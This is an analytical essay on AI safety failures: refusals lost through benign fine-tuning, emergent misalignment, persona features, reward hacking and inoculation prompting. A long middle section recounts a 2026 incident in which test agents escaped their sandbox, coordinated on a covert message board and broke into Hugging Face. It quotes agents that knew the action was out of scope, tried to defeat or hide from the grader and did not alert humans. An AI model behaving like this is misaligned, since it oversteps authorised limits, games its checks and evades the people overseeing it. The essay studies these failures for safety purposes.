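The first few words of an answer have a surprisingly large effect on whether it is harmful. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When Qi, Panda and colleagues forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1% without any safety training, because text that begins with an apology usually goes on to decline. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful answers just by making a few opening words likely. It also rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, because the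 example refusals people write don't begin with harmful content. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, in which the training signal is weak at late positions in the answer and stays weak from one update to the next.

Fine-tuning then only has to change those opening words to make the model unsafe. Instruction data consists of prompts followed by answers, and almost none of the answers begin with an apology, so training on it could plausibly make the model more likely to answer any prompt straight away.

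Guo and colleagues looked for this inside the model. They chose a set of refusal tokens and a set of compliance tokens and computed, after each layer, the

margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

for the first token of the answer. In the safe model the margin became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and further. The model still seemed to register that the request called for a refusal, and this no longer determined what it wrote.

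Guo and colleagues also copied the safe model's final-layer state into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the lost margin. They take this as evidence that the final layer is the main cause, but the result is unsurprising because the next token depends almost entirely on the final layer's state. Better evidence is how easily refusals return. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

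A second explanation is that refusals depend heavily on a few directions in the weights, so an unrelated update is more likely to disrupt refusals than knowledge. For each block of weights, Guo and colleagues computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal, the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter that probability fastest. They averaged the matrix g gᵀ over 100 harmful prompts. If a few directions dominate this matrix, refusals depend heavily on them. In the original model, the top direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals, against 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning, sensitivity along the top direction in one part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before for refusals and 1.2 times as high for science. This explanation is contested. Seth and colleagues cite work which found that safety and ability can't be separated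 so neatly into different directions, though some repair methods assume they can.

A third explanation concerns the training data. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) found that a small set of benign examples can do serious damage if they are chosen for how closely their effect on the model resembles that of harmful data. According to Fraser and colleagues, the worst examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which wouldn't normally trigger a content filter. This resemblance increases the damage but isn't necessary for it. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, it still gave unsafe answers to 54% of requests, compared with 83% for random examples. When they used a second selection method, the examples expected to be mild did more harm than random ones to one of the three models.

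Wang and colleagues suggest looking at what training changes instead of what the data contains. Llama would have answered nearly all of the Alpaca prompts anyway, so training on them hardly affects its refusals. But if the data contains many harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, training replaces those refusals with answers. In their experiments, this change carried over to harmful requests, provided that it was large and the model couldn't learn it as a narrow exception. A well-meaning developer, such as a poison control centre whose routine questions sound alarming, could easily have such data. This account doesn't explain why full fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples did so much damage. Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that novelty also matters. A model lost far less safety when they trained it on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions than when they trained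 it on the human-written answers.

### Getting the refusals back

The simplest precaution is to make smaller updates by lowering the learning rate. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) recommends this because it found that harmfulness rose and then levelled off as the learning rate increased above 0.00005. Developers can also mix refusals into their fine-tuning data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. All three rates were still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and going from 500 to 1,000 examples brought no further improvement.

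Repairing a model after fine-tuning seems to work better. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Other abilities mostly changed little, though one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Seth and colleagues compared several kinds of repair on the Llama 3.2 model whose refusals had dropped to 13.6% after training on code. Adding back a precomputed "safety" change to the weights took seconds and raised refusals to 68.0%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint took hours and raised refusals to 89.0%. Training the damaged model to avoid harmful answers raised refusals to 99.1%.

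Refusing 99.1% of harmful requests is not necessarily better than refusing 89.0%, or the 78.1% the model refused before fine-tuning, because the model may also be refusing many harmless requests. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a high refusal rate as proof of safety. Repairs can also undo the intended benefits of fine-tuning. One method in their comparison reduced a model's score on school maths problems to zero, while another left the model better at maths than before the repair.

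### Insecure code and malicious answers

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas a model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers even to people who didn't ask for anything harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

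Two controls narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Training on insecure code didn't produce it either when the user had a legitimate reason to request the code, in this case education. This rules out the idea that the insecure code itself corrupts the model.

One way to make sense of the controls is to suppose that a language model, having read an immense number of texts by and about different people, can produce the words of many kinds of character. Fine-tuning then shifts which character it plays. A small invented calculation shows why the reason for the code would matter. Suppose a helpful assistant slips a vulnerability into its code 1% of the time, a malicious one does so 50% of the time, and the odds that the assistant is malicious start at one to a million. After n examples of unrequested insecure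 code,

odds = (1 / 1,000,000) × (0.50 / 0.01)ⁿ

Each example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful by 50, so after four examples a malicious assistant is about six times as likely as a helpful one. If the user asks for insecure code to show to a class, both kinds of assistant will write it, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay about the same. Training doesn't literally compute these odds, and real models need far more than four examples, but the calculation gives the right answer for both controls.

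Harmful data may not be necessary to make a model unsafe. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training on outdated bird taxonomy unexpectedly shifted the identity a model took on.

### Looking for the persona

Researchers have found something inside a model that corresponds to a character, which makes the idea more than a metaphor. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained it on GPT-4o's base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, then looked for features that would push GPT-4o towards misalignment. The most effective one responded most strongly, in the pre-training data, to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also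 responded to jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to play somebody else. OpenAI named it the "toxic persona" feature.

Anthropic's persona vectors reach a similar place by a simpler route. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description in ordinary language of a trait, such as malice, and collects the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

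v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector, v, to its internal state h while it writes, giving h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it, without retraining. They can also measure the vector's strength during fine-tuning, as a warning that the model's character is drifting.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the persona account on four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with single features made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering also returned misaligned models nearly to their original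 rates of misaligned answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

The second steering result is much stronger evidence than the first. Strongly amplifying a villain feature should produce villainous answers whatever had caused the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. But suppressing one feature largely undoes the misalignment, which suggests that fine-tuning worked through that feature or through something closely tied to it. A narrow habit of writing bad code would fit the training data as well as a broad change in character, but *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites work by Soligo and colleagues which found that the broad change is easier for the model to learn.

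*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training, much as harmless data does. This fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that safety features grow weaker. It doesn't easily explain the educational control, in which a model trained on similar code did not become unsafe. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also reports that researchers have reproduced the effect in helpful-only models, which have little safety training to erode because developers train them to help without training them to refuse. Erosion probably contributes in ordinary chat models, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the effect.

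### How common is it?

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment with several kinds of data, including bad medical advice, and in models trained to reason at length. They disagree about how often it happens and in which models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67), and the paper suggests that smaller models lack the capacity for it. That is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with 32 billion parameters, was one of the two most affected models.

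The type of model and data may explain some of this. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), earlier work on the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families found that fine-tuning on insecure code had the effect only in versions specialised for programming. A possible reason, based on the calculation about characters, is that a vulnerability is a sign of malice only in a model that is good enough at code to have avoided it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

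Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as misalignment. A typical test asks a model open-ended questions several times and has another language model rate each answer for alignment and coherence. The coherence rating matters because aggressive fine-tuning can make a model produce nonsense, which can score badly on alignment without expressing any bad intent. Answers on the same subject as the training data can also mislead. One common test question asks how to make a quick buck, and if a model trained on risky financial advice recommends a reckless investment, the answer shows only that it learned what it was trained on. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* therefore counts an answer only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

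The judge models also need checking. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared candidate judges with human labels and notes that such a comparison can easily make them look better than they are. About 60–65% of the weight in its sample fell on answers that earlier judges had scored in agreement, and a new judge will naturally do well on those. The paper therefore also reports unweighted agreement, in which contested answers count for more. It found no clear sign that a Llama judge gained an advantage when Llama models had written some of the answers.

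Even with a perfect judge, the overall rate of misaligned answers would depend a good deal on which questions the researchers asked. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment was broad but very uneven from one question to the next. They could partly predict which questions would draw bad answers by looking at the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning.

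Minder and colleagues, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a dataset of only insecure code is an unrealistic stand-in for how developers train models, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary data. This seems right about how often the effect will occur by accident, but it does less to weaken the finding that models can generalise in this way at all.

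In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Most commercial fine-tuning services don't let developers inspect a model partway through training. For those cases, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of performance. Zhang and colleagues, however, tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. The two results are compatible if the last part of fitting the data causes the misalignment. In that case, a developer who needs that close a fit would have to prevent misalignment some other way.

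### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Developers don't usually train models on insecure code on purpose, but they do train them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where models discover cheats on their own. Learning to cheat may have the same side effects as learning to write vulnerable code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* lists reward hacks among the kinds of training data that have reproduced emergent misalignment.

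*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested models for misalignment at points throughout their training. Misalignment scores rose clearly at about the point where a model began to hack its reward, and didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. Because the experiment didn't control which models learned to hack, some other difference between the runs could explain the result, but the timing makes a coincidence less likely.

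The paper's test of a remedy, inoculation prompting, is more telling. In this method, developers add an instruction during training that presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable, and leave it out when people use the model. The paper's prompts described hacking as something an aligned model would do. Although the method isn't meant to stop the hacking, the models' misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. As with the vulnerable code in the educational control, using a hack that the instructions allow is no evidence of a bad character.

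Permission seems to work only if it comes with the task. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained models on invented documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The models affirmed this when asked, defended it in debate and under adversarial prompting, and judged their own hacks more kindly, but it didn't protect them from emergent misalignment. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the persona account, in which a model that thinks hacking is fine should conclude nothing from its own hacks. It also contrasts with the experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, where invented documents about graders did change how models wrote code. What a model affirms about hacking is therefore a poor predictor of how training on hacks will affect it.

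Inoculation has its own drawbacks. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied it to insecure code, with an instruction during training that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" brought out the misaligned behaviour fairly easily. Telling them that they write insecure code also did so to some degree, and so did telling them that they write *secure* code. The models had learned the bad behaviour and tied it to a broader cue than anybody intended. A company using such a model as a programming assistant might well trigger this behaviour with a sensible instruction.

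The instruction also has to elicit the unwanted trait before fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that inoculation works better with prompts that do this. Many prompts don't, possibly because a safe model refuses to give bad medical advice even when told to. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt and chose an instruction to play a villainous and wicked advisor, which elicited more of the misalignment. In the earlier calculation, if the assistant would still have refused under the instruction, each bad example remains surprising and keeps raising the odds that the assistant is malicious. Before training starts, a developer therefore has to know what the model is about to learn and find a prompt that already elicits it. That is feasible for a hack that turned up in an earlier run, but much less so for one that nobody has seen yet.

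## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The cheating described so far mostly stayed inside the tests and training runs where it began. In July 2026, it led to a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. The company took the intruder for an ordinary attacker, but it turned out to be a set of AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

### From "attacker" to "misaligned"

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had logged more than 17,000 events and found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It referred throughout to an "attacker" and an "adversary", and reported the matter to law enforcement. It didn't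 know which model had powered the agents, but supposed it was either a commercial model with its guardrails broken or an open one without restrictions. The press also treated the case as an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* described what "the attacker's agents" had done and noted that the company had not publicly attributed the attack.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI's research network prompted a separate investigation, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

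OpenAI (2026) published the news on 21 July under the heading "Security" and called it a "security incident during model evaluation". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman using much the same phrase. The trade press put the word "attacker" in quotation marks, as in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Others were already describing the incident in terms of AI safety. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls it a lesson about AI safety, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it marked "an important moment for AI safety". By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals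 of their assigned tasks".

It was reasonable for Hugging Face to use the word "attacker". From its side, the agents fit the Berkeley definition fairly well, since they came from outside and deliberately took things they had no permission to take. Closing the holes and replacing the credentials was the right response whoever was responsible. For OpenAI, though, the agents were the system under test, and no outsider had tampered with them. The early reading was mistaken in assuming that some person wanted the break-in.

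### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model receives a piece of software with a specified vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model with its own task and tools. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

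Two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared internal service as a message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the attack's height, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

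Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. According to Wijk and colleagues, they were clearly told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt.

### What pushed the agents out of bounds

Many of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

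(93 / 22) / (7 / 78) ≈ 47

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, so some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible.

Persistence made this worse, because an agent that had run out of legitimate options and didn't give up had only illegitimate ones left to try. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. It's hard to tell how much of this effect comes from the difficulty of the task and how much from the time spent, since an agent that can't solve its task presumably also spends longer on it.

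Training had also rewarded agents for working outside the intended limits of a task. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make its timestamp show a particular time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent explored the machine, gained full control of it and changed the timestamp. The timestamp was now correct, so the grader gave a positive reward. Another agent, asked to recreate a software library it wasn't supposed to see, was also rewarded after it obtained the original and copied it. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on.

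The message board had a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes they generalised from this to improvising their own channels, and that training then reinforced this in some cases. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the shared service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and began writing their own. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

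This account is plausible and matches the feedback loop that generally produces reward hacking. But it is OpenAI's description of its own training, and the outside investigators had no remit to check it. OpenAI hasn't reported training the same model without the faulty tasks, so it's unclear how much of the behaviour would have appeared anyway.

### Answers, or the scorer?

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune reported in July that OpenAI's early statement described the models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as trying to find the solutions online.

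Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that marks their work. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. What worried them was a passage in the ExploitGym paper, from which they concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, and those might show how the scorer worked. ("Worried" and "concluded" describe the agents' written reasoning, and don't settle whether a model has goals in a stronger sense.)

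The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
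| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model was limited to one main reason per agent, it labeled about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or records. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. They also say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt could reveal a solution or show how the scorer had treated that attempt. The order of events supports their view better, because agents that could already produce every flag had little reason to steal answers. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to hide cheating from the grader, so the disagreement is largely about which motive mattered most.

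The agents were trying to defeat a check that apparently didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no scorer that read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. "Reward hacking" is therefore a slightly awkward name for the break-in, which could not have earned the agents anything extra. The break-in fits better with what Højmark and colleagues found in o3, whose behaviour came to depend on what it believed its grader rewarded. In this case, hundreds of agents acted on a false belief about their grader.

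A wish for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did, either. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One with a large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others shared discoveries that had no clear use for their own task. This may be because OpenAI trained the agents to collaborate, but the investigators didn't examine that.

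The scoring rules gave the agents little reason to stop. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that relays a report by Fortune, cites an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. They observe that an agent that couldn't solve its task would get the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Suppose that a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and a cheat succeeds with probability p. Honesty then earns 0 and cheating earns p on average, so even a tiny chance of success favours cheating. If getting caught cost c, the average would be

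p − c(1 − p)

which is negative whenever c is greater than p / (1 − p). For a cheat with a 10% chance of success, a penalty of about 0.11 would be enough. The penalty would have to apply during training, where it could change what the model learns.

The dispute about motive matters for prevention. Keeping answers off other companies' servers would help if the agents wanted answers, but much less if they wanted to know about the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks should help in either case. In both accounts, Hugging Face was a means to an end. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* calls it a shortcut and argues that security officers need to revise their threat models accordingly. A company that considers only who would want to harm it, or what it has worth stealing, could easily overlook an agent trying to pass a test.

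### Did the agents know it was out of scope?

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

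Scruples occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some agents treated the message board as the authority to report to.

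It would be hard to call the break-in an accident like a crash or a wrong answer, because the agents crossed a boundary they had identified in their own reasoning. But this doesn't show malice towards Hugging Face, and neither OpenAI nor the investigators claim that it does.

The investigators describe several limits to their evidence. The finding that agents recognised the attack as out of scope comes from automated searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. For the wider study, they had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they missed for some time, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and might in principle have misled them on purpose. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, although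 every example the investigators found was a small test. The size of the message board is more certain, because they could trace nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to agents in their data.

The investigators' remit covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

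There were other cases that year. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, it said it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios. On 19 July, agents running another internal model took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Financiarul, again relaying Fortune, reports more than 100 such incidents across leading laboratories, with US government websites among the targets. That count was relayed through several sources and should be treated with some caution. The same article describes a more controlled experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in a hacking exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

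### Lessons for security, lessons for alignment

OpenAI's technical report divides its conclusions into two chapters, "Lessons for Security" and "Lessons for Alignment". The security chapter treats the agents much as a security team would treat any skilled intruder. They found unknown flaws, gained privileges and moved from one system to the next, so organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs a human to direct it. OpenAI recommends several independent layers of protection, and expects human attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately. The chapter helps explain how agents could get out of one company and into another, but not why agents taking a test would try to.

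OpenAI had already tried a repair that dealt only with security, and it failed. On 5 July its staff discovered that agents had taken over the shared service that carried an earlier message board. The staff shut the service down, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board. The research model had been in training while the earlier board and internet access were available, and rebuilding the service did not change what it had learned.

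The alignment chapter covers what the model had learned to do, which was to cheat, persist and improvise collaboration. It doesn't cover the software flaws, the credentials that users had exposed on the internet, or the monitoring that failed to alert OpenAI to the break-in for a week. A human intruder could have exploited the same weaknesses. Better behaviour also makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with its normal product instructions and software could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction among the 700 agents in July would still have left about seven attacking. Seven might have been too few to start a collective effort, but a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

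An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The advice is understandable, because someone looking for an outside intruder would be relieved to find one of the company's own tests, and signs of hacking are expected in a hacking test. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning and actions would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

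## Where would a failure without an attacker go in the old classification?

The agents in the July break-in behaved like intruders, but most failures without an attacker involve nothing resembling an intruder. Three examples, assuming nobody attacked the models, are a coding model that recognises its test inputs and returns the expected answers (a reward hack), a chat model that stops refusing harmful requests after training on everyday instructions (benign fine-tuning), and a model that gives malicious answers to ordinary questions after training on insecure code (emergent misalignment).

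### The three axes without an attacker

Barreno and colleagues define all three of their axes (influence, violation and specificity) in terms of the attacker. If we read those definitions literally, a failure without an attacker has no value on any axis. It's more informative to remove the attacker from each definition and see whether what remains can still sort these failures.

| | Reward hack | Benign fine-tuning | Emergent misalignment |
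|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence** | By analogy: the model's own attempts serve as training data | Applies: the data changed what the model learned | Applies: the data changed what the model learned |
| **Violation** | By analogy: the grader passes a bad program | Applies: the model answers a request it should refuse | No value: the request was harmless |
| **Specificity** | By analogy: the damage falls wherever grading is weak | By analogy: the damage covers many kinds of harmful request | By analogy: the damage is broad but uneven |

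Influence is the part of the old classification that fits these failures best. The fine-tuning data changed these models much as the dictionary emails changed SpamBayes, so a developer knows to look for the cause in the training data. The reward hack fits less well, partly because nobody planted the cheat. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) also describes a counterpart outside training, in which a deployed agent gets an incomplete task description and follows the easiest plan that satisfies its wording. This looks exploratory because no training takes place. The same tendency to cheat could therefore count as causative while a developer trains the model and exploratory once a customer uses it.

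The violation axis works for lost refusals if we think of a chat model as sorting requests into those it should answer and those it shouldn't. Answering a harmful request is then a false negative, and refusing a harmless one, as an over-repaired model might, is a false positive. Emergent misalignment doesn't fit this scheme, because a model that answers a question about dinner with advice to poison somebody hasn't mistaken a harmful question for a harmless one. Barreno and colleagues admitted that extending their analysis beyond two labels "is not straightforward". We could stretch integrity to mean any harmful output, but it would then cover ordinary mistakes too.

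The specificity axis loses the most meaning. In the bid-blocking attack on SpamBayes, the defender could infer what the contractor was after from how narrow the attack was. Without an attacker, the axis describes only how far the damage spreads, which a developer has to measure afterwards.

### A gap in the formula

Although the 2010 framework has no class for reward hacking, its mathematics has room for the cause. The loss in the training formula only approximates true cost, so the cost of a finished system splits into three parts:

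true cost in use = training loss + (loss in use − training loss) + (true cost in use − loss in use)

The first bracket is zero, on average, if the data comes from a stationary distribution and the model hasn't overfitted its training set. Barreno and colleagues concentrate on attackers who break stationarity, but they note that real data often shifts without one. The CoinRun agent's failure fits here because the coin moved without an attacker's involvement.

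Reward hacking belongs in the second bracket. In the toy calculation of a model that learns to cheat, the average reward after 30 updates was 0.90 and the average real value was 0.01. If loss is one minus reward and cost is one minus real value, the formula gives 0.99 = 0.10 + 0 + 0.89. Of that cost, 0.89 comes from the difference between what the developers measured and what they wanted.

In the Berkeley game, the defender chooses the loss function as part of choosing H. A bad loss function is therefore a poor first move by the defender, and it harms the defender whether or not an attacker plays. The framework can be used to calculate the harm from a reward hack, but it classifies threats only by what the attacker does.

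### Four candidates for the role

Perhaps something else fills the attacker's role in these failures, and researchers have overlooked it. The obvious candidates are the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to raise its reward or lower its loss), the trained model, and the developer. The role may also be empty.

Security research sets some conditions for the role of attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls for a clear account of the attacker's goals, knowledge and possible actions. The goals need not be the exact opposite of the defender's. In an example from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an intruder trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs it to make one particular mistake and gains nothing from being mistaken for just anybody. *SoK* (2024) adds that the order of moves, and whether the game repeats, are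 key to understanding the problem in practice.

A useful threat model also limits the attacker's capability in advance. Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li for an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples. In general, such an attacker can stop a learner from reliably achieving an error rate of ε if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error rate of 10%, control of about 9.1% of the data is enough. A defender can use this figure, for instance, to limit how much data any one source may contribute.

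| Candidate | Opposed goal? | Capability bounded in advance? | Place in the order of moves? | Adapts to defences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser** | Only where the reward is wrong | Partly, by limits on training | Inside the defender's own move | Yes, if they affect the reward |
| **Trained model** | Sometimes | Poorly | After training | Sometimes, during a task |
| **Developer** | Only if malicious | No | First, as the defender | Usually by cooperating |
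| **Nobody** | No | Nothing to bound | None | No |

The optimiser could reasonably be classed as the attacker, but in only one of the three failures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", a static object that can't respond to attempts to game it. When a developer fine-tunes a chat model on everyday instructions, however, the optimiser lowers the loss on those instructions, and the model may well get better at them. The damage is to requests that the loss doesn't cover, so the optimiser has no opposed goal, even by analogy.

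An optimiser can adapt to a defence only if the defence affects the reward. With the agents' written reasoning, Belenky and colleagues' detector caught 83% of reward hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it caught under 9% when they removed that text. A human attacker who learned this would delete the reasoning. Training could reach the same result if the detector's verdict reduced the reward, but it wouldn't respond to a detector that only wrote to a log.

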